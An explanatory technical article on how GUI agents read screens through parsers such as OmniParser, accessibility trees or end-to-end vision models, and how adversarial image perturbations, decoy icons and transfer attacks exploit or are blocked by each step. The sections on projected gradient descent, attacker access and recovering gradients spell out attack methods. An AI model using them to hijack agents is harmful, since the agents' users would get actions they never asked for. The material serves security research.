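# How GUI agents read the screen, and what that means for adversarial attacks

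## How a GUI agent gets from a screenshot to a click

A GUI agent is a program that operates a computer or phone through its graphical interface. It takes a screenshot, uses a vision-language model to choose an action, and issues a click or keystrokes. A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. An adversarial attack on the agent changes what is on the screen so that the agent does something its user didn't ask for. For example, the attack can shift the brightness of an image on a web page by a few levels, too little for a person to notice.

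Attackers usually find these faint alterations by computing how the model's output depends on each pixel. The computation must follow that dependence through every step between the pixels and the output, but many GUI agents include steps where it can't. How much these steps protect an agent depends on how it reads the screen.

### One step of the agent loop

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, gives the example of a user asking an agent to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The agent repeats one cycle until it finishes the task.

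Each cycle starts with a screenshot. At 1280 by 720, it has 921,600 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value from 0 to 255. Models accept images only up to a certain size, so larger screenshots have to be shrunk first. Developers often do this in their own code, and an attacker may not know which resizing algorithm they use. Anthropic's models can also zoom in by having one region captured again at full resolution, so the model receives that region at two different scales.

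Some agents then run a screen parser, which turns the screenshot into a list of interface elements with positions and descriptions. The parser may also draw numbered boxes over the screenshot, a technique known as Set-of-Marks, so that the model can refer to an element by number without working out where it is. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent of this type in *MIP against Agent*. Its parser found 18 elements on a desktop and 62 on a social media page.

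The model receives the image along with text: the user's request, standing instructions, a record of earlier steps and, if there is a parser, the list of elements. In the agent that Aichberger and colleagues attacked, this text came to roughly 4,000 tokens (word fragments) on the desktop and 5,200 on the social media page. The model's output is also text, usually some reasoning about the screen, a plan, and a command.

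An action parser, which is ordinary code, extracts the command from the model's output and converts it into a click, keystroke or script. According to Google's *Computer use* documentation, Gemini models give positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid, and the developer's code rescales them to the screen. On a screen of 1440 by 900 pixels, the grid position (450, 120) becomes the pixel position (648, 108). The conversion doesn't check whether the position makes sense. Orgo, which supplies virtual computers for agents, warns that using the wrong screen size in the conversion can send a click meant for x = 1200 to x = 960 without raising an error.

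Finally, the developer's application performs the action and captures a new screenshot. One turn can contain several actions, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, so it can complete a multistep operation. Anthropic therefore advises developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action.

In symbols, let $s$ be the screenshot, $g$ the screen parser, $f$ the model, $a$ the action parser and $p$ the text from the user and the developer. An agent with a parser computes

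$$\text{action} = a(f(p,\, g(s)))$$

where $g(s)$ stands for both the annotated screenshot and the list of elements. An agent without one computes $a(f(p, s))$. Aichberger and colleagues, from whom most of this notation comes, write resizing as a function of its own; here it counts as part of $f$. The attacker contributes a perturbation $\delta$, an array of the same shape as the screenshot, so that the agent captures $s + \delta$ in place of $s$.

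### Three ways to perceive a screen

The default agent of Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment with 154 tasks, uses the parser design. Its recommended parser, OmniParser, combines an icon detector with optical character recognition (OCR), which locates and reads text in an image. This design suits a general-purpose model that understands a screen reasonably well but is poor at pointing to an exact position on it.

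Another design avoids most of the visual work by having the agent read the page source or the accessibility tree, a structured description of the interface that operating systems and browsers already keep for screen readers and other assistive software. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, uses the labels and roles that web developers add for screen readers, according to OpenAI's help page *Publishers and Developers*. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model receives lines such as "button Search", each with a reference number, and can select an element by its number. The number still works after the layout shifts, while a pixel position may not. Interfaces drawn on a canvas, embedded video and remote desktops often have no useful entry in the tree, so the model goes back to screenshots and coordinates for those. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a collection of training data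 for desktop agents, describes accessibility trees as often noisy or incomplete.

An end-to-end model uses neither aid and outputs an action or a pair of coordinates directly from the raw screenshot. UI-TARS is a well-known open example. These models must learn grounding, or finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to, and they have improved quickly. On UI-Vision, a benchmark of professional desktop software, Nayak and colleagues list scores of 25.5% for the largest UI-TARS model, the previous best, and 47.7% for MAI-UI-32B, which came about a year later.

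Real agents mix these approaches. *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) surveys phone agents and lists AppAgent, which gave its model both a screenshot with numbered boxes and the phone's own structured description of the screen.

In late 2026, the leading agents work differently on the desktop and on the web. On the desktop they are end-to-end, judging by their documentation. Anthropic describes its computer use tool, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, as working through screenshots and coordinates alone. Google's loop has the same form. OpenAI offers a tool that takes screenshots and returns clicks, with GPT-6.2 Sol in its example, but for GPT-6 Astra it recommends having the model write a short program that moves the mouse and types, then returns screenshots of the result. In that setup the action parser is a code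 interpreter, but the model still perceives the screen visually.

On the web, agents can once again use page structure. OpenAI has a separate set of browser tools that can supply page text and a list of elements. Anthropic has also added a browser tool, and its *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API* claims that agents target web elements more reliably with this tool than with pixels alone.

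None of these documented interfaces includes a separate icon detector. This fits the shift from pipelines to end-to-end models that Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe across the field in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*. However, an interface's documentation can't establish exactly what a company runs on its servers. Anthropic, for example, passes screenshots through additional classifiers that check for planted instructions. Still, findings about attacks on icon detectors probably apply mainly to open-source and research agents. A more basic obstacle to attacking the commercial desktop agents is that their model weights are secret.

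### What a gradient tells an attacker

Suppose the attacker wants the model to produce a particular text $y$. The loss $L$ is a number that falls as the probability the model gives $y$ rises. The gradient of the loss with respect to the screenshot has one entry for each colour value, or 2,764,800 entries for a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that colour value increases. If an entry is negative, raising that value slightly would make $y$ more likely.

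Someone who has the model's weights can compute all these entries at once, with about as much computation as running the model a few times. An attacker who could see only the loss would have to change each value slightly and rerun the model each time, which would take about 2.8 million runs to get the same information.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns the gradient into an attack by taking many small steps and returning to an allowed range after each. In its common form, one step is

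$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\, \epsilon]}\Big(\delta - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f(p, s+\delta),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is the size bound, the furthest any colour value may end up from where it started. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive, negative or zero, so every value with a nonzero entry moves by the same amount.

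In a simple example, one red value starts at 120, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 3$. Its gradient entry is negative, so the first step raises $\delta$ from 0 to 3 and the screen shows 123. The entry is still negative at the second step, so $\delta$ rises to 6. A third step would raise it to 9, which exceeds the bound, so it is clipped to 8 and the screen shows 128. The other 2.8 million values have also changed, so the gradient entry for this one may have turned positive. If so, the fourth step lowers $\delta$ to 5. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each step because it only describes the effect of small changes to the current image.

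Screens add further constraints. A red value that starts at 250 can't rise above 255, even if the size bound would allow it. Pixel values are whole numbers, so Aichberger and colleagues round after every step. They also set $\delta$ to zero outside the part of the screen that the attacker controls.

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute a gradient from the output back to the pixels. In an agent with a parser, part of the path from $s$ to the output runs through the parser $g$. Its boxes and strings change in discrete jumps, so the attacker gets no usable gradient through that part.

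### Access, goals and transfer

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights, and can run PGD directly where the path is differentiable. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system. Aichberger and colleagues, for example, had the model's weights but tested their images with user requests, screen layouts and a screen parser that they had not used to make the images. A black-box attacker has only the system's outputs.

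Studies use the term "black-box" loosely. In the survey of phone agents, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the victim's device, agent or task. In the 2026 study, which places decoy icons on screenshots, the black-box attacker also has no access to weights, but knows the instruction and the correct place to click, and can query a model repeatedly while searching for a good decoy. The second attacker has much more help, so a success rate from one setting is weak evidence about the other.

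Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the agent does anything wrong, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the agent does the particular thing the attacker chose. The decoy study measures both. It counts a click that misses the right element as an untargeted success and a click on the planted icon as a targeted one. After a first successful attack, models clicked the planted icon in over 15% of further independent trials, compared with less than 1% for icons placed at random. Aichberger and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the model's output had to match a chosen text exactly. An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attack reaches its stated goal, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that goal.

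Transfer is what an attacker without the weights often relies on. The attacker builds the attack against a surrogate, a model whose gradients are available, and hopes that it also works on the real one. Aichberger and colleagues' results show how much depends on what has changed between the two:

- Images made for a single screenshot failed completely on other screenshots.
- Images made with 12 requests and 12 screenshots together worked every time on new ones, when the model always picked its most probable next token.
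- Under the same condition, an unfamiliar screen parser lowered the success rate to between 40% and 98%, depending on the setting and the goal.
- An image made for three versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 did not transfer effectively to a fourth. The fourth was the base version of a model whose instruction-tuned version was among the three, so even a close relative was too far away.

Decoy icons seem to behave differently from faint perturbations. Yang and colleagues tested them on 19 models from 8 families. Icons developed against two different source models had success rates within about one percentage point of each other on every shared target. The paper calls this near-perfect transfer, but some targets were much harder to fool than others, so the comparison more directly shows that the choice of source model hardly matters. The two attacks probably differ because a faint perturbation exploits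 one network's particular weights, while a decoy icon exploits a resemblance that confuses many models.

### Who controls the pixels

An attacker outside the machine rarely controls the whole screen, but several kinds of people can place an image on part of it. Advertisers can buy space on other people's pages and target the groups most likely to use agents. Anyone with a social media account can post a picture. App makers choose their icon on a phone's home screen, and people who upload wallpapers or send PDF files supply images that users open voluntarily. Site owners have the most room because they control the entire page.

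Researchers use a mask to mark the region of the screen that the attacker may change. Yang and colleagues require this region to be a small fraction of the phone's screen, to avoid notice. In Aichberger and colleagues' experiments, the patch took up about one-seventh of the screenshot, which is fairly generous to the attacker. They also assumed that no desktop icon covered the patch and that the malicious post came first in the feed. A real attacker can't arrange either condition, so the attack depends on the agent scrolling to the right place with no other window covering the patch.

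The three designs differ in whose content reaches the agent. A site owner controls the page source as well as the images, and so can put text directly into the accessibility tree without perturbing an image. An advertiser who supplies only an image has little influence on an agent that reads only the tree. But Anthropic's browser tool also takes screenshots, so the image can still reach the model.

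## How a screen parser finds elements and reads text

Suppose a window 400 pixels wide and 200 high contains a text field with the file name "letter.txt", a "Save" button, and a gear icon with no text. A vision-language model that is poor at pointing would benefit most from a short list of these three elements and their positions. A screen parser has to produce that list from the window's 240,000 colour values, three for each pixel.

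OmniParser, a free parser from Microsoft, does this with an icon detector, OCR, and a captioner that describes icons in words. Lu, Yang and colleagues built it (*OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, 2024) because GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision-language model, couldn't give the exact position of a button. Set-of-Marks helped, but agents usually took the boxes from a web page's source, so the method worked only in a browser. OmniParser needs only the screenshot. It processes the example window as follows, with invented but realistic numbers.

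### Finding the elements

OmniParser's original icon detector is a fine-tuned YOLOv8, one of a widely used family of fast object detectors. YOLOv8 lays a coarse, a medium and a fine grid over the image and proposes one box for each grid cell. Each box has four numbers for its position and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An image of 640 by 640 pixels always produces 8,400 candidate boxes, even if the screen is blank. Five of the candidates for the example window might be:

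| Candidate | Left, top, right, bottom | Confidence | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300, 40, 380, 70 | 0.91 | "Save" button |
| B | 304, 42, 384, 72 | 0.78 | "Save" button, slightly off |
| C | 350, 140, 374, 164 | 0.64 | gear icon |
| D | 20, 40, 280, 70 | 0.55 | text field |
| E | 100, 120, 160, 150 | 0.02 | empty background |

The last column is only for orientation, since the detector outputs positions and scores but no names.

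A confidence threshold removes the weakest candidates, so the number of elements the parser finds depends partly on this setting. Replicate, which hosts version 2 of OmniParser, sets it at 0.05 by default, which removes E. This is low for a detector and lets through many doubtful boxes in order to miss fewer real elements. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which uses OmniParser to measure how crowded computer-generated interfaces are, repeats its measurements at three thresholds, the middle one being 0.15.

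Candidates A and B are the same button. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deals with such duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and then does the same with the next box that is left. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

A and B each cover 2,400 pixels and share 2,128 of them. Their union is 2,400 + 2,400 − 2,128 = 2,672 pixels, so their IoU is 2,128 / 2,672, or about 0.80. OmniParser's code sets the detector's IoU limit at 0.1, so the detector discards B.

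Such a strict limit can also delete real elements. If a clickable icon of 16 by 16 pixels sits inside a clickable square of 30 by 30, their IoU is 256/900, or 0.28, so the detector keeps only the box with the higher confidence. In the earlier example, C and D don't overlap any other box, so the detector's final output is A, C and D.

### Reading the text

OCR runs on the same screenshot independently of the icon detector. OmniParser's code can use either of two open-source packages, EasyOCR or PaddleOCR. Each package uses one neural network to find the text and then another to read it.

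The first network outputs a map estimating how likely each position in the image is to belong to text. Along one row of pixels through the word "Save", sampled every few pixels, the values might be 0.02, 0.05, 0.71, 0.88, 0.90, 0.83, 0.64, 0.08. With a threshold of 0.3, this row becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The software then groups neighbouring 1s into regions and draws a box around each region. PaddleOCR's network learns to mark a slightly shrunken core of each piece of text, which keeps adjacent lines from merging, so the software enlarges the boxes afterwards. The example window now has two text boxes, at (322, 47, 358, 63) and (28, 47, 90, 63), but the software has not yet read the text inside them.

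For the second network, the software cuts out each text box and scales it to a fixed height. The network treats the strip as a series of narrow vertical slices, called frames. For each frame it outputs a probability for every character it can recognise, plus one for a special "blank" symbol that stands for no new character. The most probable symbols for the button might be:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
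|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | S | S | blank | a | v | v | e | blank |
| Probability | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Wide letters span several frames, so there are more symbols than letters. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) converts the symbols into text. It merges repeated symbols, which leaves S, blank, a, v, e, blank, and then drops the blanks, which leaves "Save".

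The blank makes double letters possible. In "letter.txt" the network has to output a blank between the two neighbouring t's. If it doesn't, CTC merges them and the parser reads "leter.txt".

CTC also defines the probability of a whole word. Let $\pi$ be a sequence with one symbol for each of the $T$ frames, and let $p_t(\pi_t)$ be the probability of its symbol in frame $t$. The probability of a word $w$ is the sum over all sequences that reduce to it:

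$$P(w) = \sum_{\pi \,\to\, w} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t)$$

Developers train the network with this sum because their training images are labeled with the correct word but not with the position of each letter. When reading, the software usually picks the most probable symbol in each frame, which can miss the text with the highest total probability. Suppose there are two frames, and in each the letter "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank 0.6. The software picks two blanks and outputs no text, which has probability 0.36. Three sequences reduce to "a" (a then blank, blank then a, and a twice), and together they have probability 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.64.

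OCR also gives each string a confidence score. When OmniParser uses PaddleOCR, it discards strings that score 0.5 or less before they reach the list, unless the user changes the limit.

### From boxes to a numbered list

The parser now has three boxes from the detector and two strings with boxes from OCR, and some of them describe the same element. Lu and colleagues remove boxes that overlap by more than 90%. OmniParser's code measures overlap as the largest of three numbers: the IoU, the share of the first box that the second covers, and the share of the second that the first covers. The word "Save" lies entirely inside its button, so their overlap is 100%. IoU alone would give only 0.24, because the word covers 576 of the button's 2,400 pixels.

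Deleting one of the two boxes would lose either the word or the full clickable area. In a later version of the code, if more than 80% of a text box lies inside a detector box, the parser uses the text as the detector box's label and removes the separate text box. If a detector box lies inside a text box, the parser drops the detector box, which can lose a small link within a longer line of text.

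Lu and colleagues describe a related failure. An agent had to click the word "MORE", but OCR had drawn one box around a longer stretch of text that included it. The agent clicked the centre of that box and missed the link.

The gear has no text, so it goes to the captioner. OmniParser's code crops the gear's box, resizes it to 64 by 64 pixels and generates a description of at most 20 tokens. The captioner in the 2024 paper was a version of BLIP-2, a general model for describing images, fine-tuned on interface icons. Fine-tuning changed its description of a gear from "a grey and white image of a gear wheel" to "Settings".

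The captioner receives only the cropped image of an element, without the rest of the screen for context. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, three dots opened a menu with more information, but the captioner described them as a loading indicator, which three dots can be on other screens.

Finally, the parser numbers the elements, with the ones that already have text first. It gives positions as fractions of the window's width and height:

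| Number | Type | Left, top, right, bottom | Interactive | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | icon | 0.75, 0.20, 0.95, 0.35 | yes | Save |
| 1 | icon | 0.05, 0.20, 0.70, 0.35 | yes | letter.txt |
| 2 | icon | 0.875, 0.70, 0.935, 0.82 | yes | Settings |

The vision-language model receives this list as text, along with a copy of the screenshot on which the parser has drawn the numbered boxes. A small algorithm places each number so that it overlaps the other boxes as little as possible. If the model chooses element 0, the agent's code clicks the centre of its box, at (340, 55).

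OmniParser labels everything that comes from the detector as an "icon", so entry 1 doesn't show that the element is a text field, and the model has to infer this from the picture. A small drop in a box's confidence, from 0.051 to 0.049, removes its whole entry from the list. This is one of the jumps that block gradients.

Real screens are much more crowded than the example. In one run on a screenshot of Microsoft Word, OmniParser's detector found 115 boxes, and the final list had 126 elements, 77 of which needed captions. The captioner labeled two different icons "Paragraph Options". It labeled another "M0,0L9,0 4.5,5z", which is code for drawing a small triangle on a web page and presumably came from its training data.

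Duplicate labels cause errors. In an example from Lu and colleagues, GPT-4V failed to pick the switch for 7:30 in an alarm app with seven identical switches.

### What training on interfaces added

To train the detector, Lu and colleagues sampled 100,000 popular web addresses and read the positions of interactive elements from each page's source. This gave them 66,990 labelled screenshots without anyone drawing boxes, and they used 63,641 for training. The method works only for web pages. For desktop software, Nayak and colleagues note that automatic labelling often produces misaligned boxes. For their own desktop dataset, they had people label over 3.6 million elements in 56,000 screenshots.

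The captioner was trained on a smaller set of 7,185 icons and their descriptions. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and noted in them when it judged that a crop didn't show an app icon.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the descriptions help GPT-4V on 112 handmade tasks. The model saw a screenshot with numbered boxes and had to give the number of the box that matched an instruction, such as clicking on "settings". It chose correctly in 70.5% of tasks with the screenshot alone, and in 93.8% when it also had the list of texts and icon descriptions. The gain was largest on crowded screens. Accuracy rose from 62% to 90% with more than 40 boxes, and from 91.3% to 100% with fewer than 10. Every task referred to an element that OmniParser had already found, so the test doesn't measure how often OmniParser misses elements.

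The second test used ScreenSpot, a benchmark of over 600 screenshots from phones, desktops and the web. GPT-4V alone found the right place in 16.2% of cases, and with the full OmniParser it reached 73.0%. At the time that was well ahead of models trained specifically for interfaces, the best of which in the comparison reached 53.4%. The paper also tested versions with Grounding DINO in place of the fine-tuned detector. Grounding DINO is a general detector that takes a phrase such as "icon" along with the image and looks for regions that match it. The results, in percent, separate the effect of the detector from that of the descriptions:

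| Parser used with GPT-4V | Phone text | Phone icons | Desktop text | Desktop icons | Web text | Web icons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, no descriptions | 92.7 | 49.4 | 64.9 | 26.3 | 77.3 | 39.7 | 58.4 |
| Grounding DINO, with descriptions | 94.8 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 44.9 | 83.0 | 45.1 | 68.7 |
| Fine-tuned detector, with descriptions | 93.9 | 57.0 | 91.3 | 63.6 | 81.3 | 51.0 | 73.0 |

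The descriptions, which here include the OCR text, added about 10 percentage points, and the fine-tuned detector added another 4. Nearly all of the detector's gain came from icons, especially on the desktop. It made little difference for text, where results were sometimes slightly worse.

These results probably overstate how well the descriptions work on new screens. The captioner was trained on 7,185 icons from ScreenSpot screenshots, and the handmade test also used ScreenSpot screenshots. The training data therefore included icons from the images used to evaluate the captioner, although their descriptions came from GPT-4o, not from the benchmark's answers.

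OmniParser also improved results elsewhere, by smaller margins. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, GPT-4V got 42.0% of steps right on unfamiliar kinds of website with OmniParser, compared with 36.8% with element descriptions taken from the page source. For new tasks on familiar sites, the page source descriptions did slightly better, at 40.2% against 39.4%.

A simpler parser can combine Grounding DINO with Tesseract, an open-source OCR engine, and needs no training on interfaces. Tesseract's developers built it mainly for scanned documents. It converts the page to black and white, groups connected shapes into lines, and reads each line with a neural network. This method works less well on small coloured letters over a picture than on print on paper.

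In the example window, such a parser could find the button and read "Save". The gear would get a numbered box but no description, since neither component writes captions. The vision-language model would have to recognise the gear from the marked picture, which GPT-4V did badly on crowded screens.

When software offers no usable accessibility information, *AUTO-Explorer* (Guo, Gao and Shou, 2025) reads text with Google's OCR service and finds icons by template matching, which searches the screenshot for stored pictures of known icons. These pictures come from the program's installation folder, or a person crops them by hand. Someone has to label each picture once, so the method suits a few chosen programs better than arbitrary screens.

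### Later versions and successors

According to Microsoft's version history, OmniParser 1.5, from November 2024, detects smaller icons and predicts whether each element is interactive. Version 2, from February 2025, used more training data for both the detector and the captioner, and replaced BLIP-2 with Florence-2, a smaller captioning model.

*OmniParser V2* reports that feeding the captioner smaller images cut the delay by 60%. With GPT-4o, version 2 scored 39.6% on ScreenSpot Pro, a benchmark with high-resolution screens and tiny targets, while GPT-4o alone scored 0.8%. In July 2026 Microsoft added a detector based on YOLOv9. It has a more permissive licence than the earlier detectors, which should make it easier to build into commercial products.

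Parsers of this kind are still in use, although the leading companies' documented interfaces include no separate icon detector. Microsoft Research's *WEF 2025 Leave Behind OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (2025), a short handout, recommends OmniParser to people who want an agent but don't have the resources to fine-tune a model. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) notes that using it requires two additional models.

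Other systems also use parts of OmniParser. *GPA* (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026) presents a Salesforce program that repeats an on-screen task after a single demonstration. The program uses a statistical method to locate elements even when detections are uncertain. Its detector is another YOLO model and runs through OmniParser's code, according to the detector's description, *GUI Process Automation*.

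A different kind of successor replaces the chain of components with a single model. In *ScreenParse*, Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained ScreenVLM, a vision-language model with only 316 million parameters, to write out the whole screen as a kind of markup. For each element, it generates a type, four coordinates on a grid from 0 to 500, and any text. The "Save" button would become a button at 375, 100, 475, 175 with the text "Save". Because the model generates all of this token by token, it uses no NMS or CTC.

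It also distinguishes 55 types of element, so a text field no longer looks like an icon. The grid is fairly coarse, however, with steps of almost 4 pixels on a screen 1,920 pixels wide.

ScreenVLM's developers trained it on about 771,000 web pages with 21 million labelled elements. Like Lu and colleagues, they took the labels from page source, but they had a larger vision-language model correct the element types and filter out badly labelled pages. They also gave types and positions extra weight during training, because long passages of text would otherwise dominate and a small error in a position can make an element useless.

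### How much of the screen a parser finds

The model can't choose an element by number if the element is missing from the numbered list. *GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in Word, Excel and PowerPoint by comparing parsers' output with the controls listed by Windows' accessibility interface, across a test set of over 26,000 steps.

A parser's box counts as correct if its IoU with a real element is above 0.5, and each box and each element can be matched only once. Precision is the share of the parser's boxes that match a real element, recall is the share of real elements that the parser found, and F1 combines the two. The researchers calculated all three for each screenshot, then averaged each metric across screenshots.

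| Model | Application | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniParser V2 | Word | 0.396 | 0.525 | 0.444 |
| OmniParser V2 | Excel | 0.431 | 0.217 | 0.270 |
| OmniParser V2 | PowerPoint | 0.418 | 0.590 | 0.481 |
| OmniParser V2 | all | 0.413 | 0.462 | 0.408 |
| o3 | all | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5 | all | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.089 |

OmniParser V2 found fewer than half of the elements, barely more than the first version, which had a recall of 0.459. It still did far better than the general models of 2025 when Mu and colleagues prompted them for the same list. Excel lowers the average recall. Its screenshots have a mean of about 410 elements, compared with 79 for Word, probably because the accessibility interface lists individual cells. A detector trained to find buttons and icons on web pages is unlikely to draw a box around every empty cell, and an agent rarely needs those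 boxes.

The IoU rule also makes the parser look worse than it would be in use. If the parser draws a 16-by-16-pixel box around an icon of the same size, but places it 4 pixels too far right and 4 too low, the two share 144 pixels out of a union of 368. The IoU is 0.39, so the element counts as missed, even though a click on the centre of the box would land on the icon.

Results on ScreenSpot fit this explanation. Gurbuz and colleagues found that OmniParser V2's boxes matched only 48% of desktop targets at an IoU of at least 0.5. The original OmniParser, with GPT-4V choosing the element, had clicked in the right place for 91% of desktop text targets and 64% of desktop icons.

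Icons in unfamiliar software are a more serious weakness. Guo and colleagues tested OmniParser on 4,800 human-labelled targets in desktop programs and on websites, using a more lenient IoU limit of 0.3. OmniParser got 41% of text targets right but only 14% of icons, and 6% of icons in office and document software. Some of these errors may come from choosing the wrong element for a description, since the test asks for one particular target. Even so, OmniParser was almost three times as accurate on text as on icons. The ratio was about one and a half on ScreenSpot, where the captioner had trained on the benchmark's images.

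Newer parsers haven't clearly solved the problem. Gurbuz and colleagues measure PageIoU, the overlap between the total area of all predicted boxes and the total area of all real elements. On their own test set of web pages, ScreenVLM scored 0.606 and OmniParser V2 scored 0.270. Part of that difference arises because their labels include containers such as navigation bars and cards, while OmniParser detects clickable elements. Training OmniParser's detector on the new dataset raised its score to 0.503.

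On desktop software, however, the unmodified OmniParser V2 scored higher than ScreenVLM, at 0.361 compared with 0.251. PageIoU also doesn't measure whether the boxes separate one element from the next. On phone screenshots, ScreenVLM's boxes covered 85% of the target area, but only 7% of the targets had a separate box that fitted them.

Another experiment by Mu and colleagues indicates that a complete list of elements helps models choose the right action. They asked models for the next action in an office task, first from the screenshot alone, then from the screenshot with numbered boxes drawn on it and the accessibility interface's list of elements. GPT-4.1's share of correct steps rose from 2.8% to 39.2%, and GPT-5's from 8.6% to 34.9%.

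## Where the gradient is lost, and when it can be recovered

The screen parser as a whole is non-differentiable, as Aichberger and colleagues say, but the neural networks that perform most of its processing are differentiable. Developers train icon detectors, OCR networks and captioners by gradient descent, which requires the derivative of a loss with respect to every weight. Carrying the same calculation back to the input gives the derivative with respect to every pixel. Anyone can do this for OmniParser's fine-tuned detector and captioner, because Microsoft included both in its *OmniParser v2.0* release.

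The gradient disappears in the ordinary code between and after the networks. Let $v$ be the detector's raw output, $u$ what the next step makes of it, and $L$ the attacker's loss. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive steps:

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \frac{dL}{du} \cdot \frac{du}{dv} \cdot \frac{dv}{ds}$$

If $du/dv$ is zero, the whole product is zero, however informative the other two factors are.

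### What stops the gradient

In some steps, the output stays constant as the input changes, then suddenly jumps. Rounding is the simplest case. It turns both 123.2 and 123.3 into 123, but once the input passes 123.5, the output jumps to 124. The derivative of such a function is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps (Schoenbauer, Moro et al., 2024, *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*). Confidence thresholds, NMS and the choice of the most probable character all behave this way.

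Rounding obstructs an attacker mainly because its derivative is zero nearly everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to work out which way to move. The missing derivative at the jump is a smaller problem. Many neural networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has no derivative at exactly zero. *Autograd mechanics*, a page in the documentation for the widely used machine learning library PyTorch, gives rules for filling in a value at such points, and training works fine. "Non-differentiable" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what protects a parser, because the protection depends on whether the gradient is useful.

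Other steps produce outputs that can't change gradually. A list can have 18 or 19 elements, but not 18.3, and no string is halfway between "Save" and "Sale". The vision-language model's software also converts the parser's list in the prompt to numbered tokens. The numbers are only labels, so tokens 4,127 and 4,128 may have unrelated meanings.

Resizing is differentiable, but the agent's software can prevent the gradient from being calculated. Suppose an agent halves the width and height of its screenshot by averaging each block of four pixels. Red values of 120, 124, 128 and 132 become 126, and raising any one of them by 4 raises the result by 1, so each derivative is 0.25. PyTorch can calculate this only if it records the operation as it runs. If the agent's code resizes the image with a separate library, PyTorch has no record of the operation. Developers also often run models in PyTorch's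 inference mode, which is faster because it records nothing. An attacker with the weights can avoid both obstacles by rewriting the resizing step in PyTorch and running the networks in normal mode.

Resizing often comes with rounding, however. Raising one of the four values by 1 gives an average of 126.25, which becomes 126 again.

For an agent like the one in Windows Agent Arena, the steps compare as follows:

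| Step | Useful gradient? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8-bit pixels | No | Flat between jumps |
| Resizing | Yes, if rewritten | Averages of nearby pixels |
| Icon detector's network | Yes | Trained by gradient descent |
| Confidence threshold and NMS | Not for which boxes remain | Boxes appear or vanish |
| OCR's text-finding network | Yes | Trained by gradient descent |
| Grouping pixels into text boxes | No | Each position counts as text or not |
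| OCR's reading network | Yes, for a fixed crop | Trained by gradient descent |
| Picking characters, merging repeats | No | Text changes in jumps |
| Captioner's network | Yes, for a fixed crop | Trained by gradient descent |
| Picking the caption's tokens | No | Text changes in jumps |
| Drawing numbered boxes | Yes, away from the drawing | Other pixels pass through unchanged |
| Writing the list into the prompt | No | The result is text |
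| Vision-language model | Yes, from image to token probabilities | Trained by gradient descent |
| Picking output tokens, parsing the action | No | The result is a command |

The last two rows also apply to an end-to-end model, but it is still vulnerable to PGD. The attacker's loss uses the probability of the target text, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through token selection or the action parser.

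### A box that comes back

A small change to the detected boxes can change a parser's list, because non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes any box that overlaps a higher-confidence box by more than a set limit. *FeatureNMS* (2020) gives 0.5 as a common limit, and OmniParser uses a stricter 0.1. PyTorch's *nms* function returns the positions of the surviving boxes in the original list, ordered by confidence. These positions are whole numbers, so the function passes back no gradient.

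Suppose a detector finds a "Reply" button between x = 100 and x = 200, with confidence 0.90. It also proposes a second box of the same size, with confidence 0.70, further to the right so that it includes a small arrow beside the button. Both boxes are 40 pixels high and vertically aligned. An "Archive" button (0.60) and a "Print" button (0.50) are elsewhere on the screen. If the second box starts at x = 132, the two boxes share 68 × 40 = 2,720 pixels out of a union of 5,280, so their IoU is 0.52.

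An attacker's perturbation now pushes the arrow's box to the right:

| Arrow's box starts at | IoU with "Reply" | Numbered list |
|---|---|---|
| 132 | 0.52 | 0 Reply, 1 Archive, 2 Print |
| 133 | 0.504 | 0 Reply, 1 Archive, 2 Print |
| 134 | 0.49 | 0 Reply, 1 arrow, 2 Archive, 3 Print |

The first pixel of movement doesn't change the list. The second restores a deleted box and renumbers "Archive" and "Print". This parser numbers elements by confidence. OmniParser puts elements with text first, so there the arrow would raise the numbers of only the elements listed after it. The restored box can also cause other boxes to be deleted, because NMS compares it with every box with lower confidence.

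The vision-language model may still choose the right number from the new list. But the prompt has changed from entry 1 onwards, and that may be enough to stop an adversarial image made for the old prompt from working.

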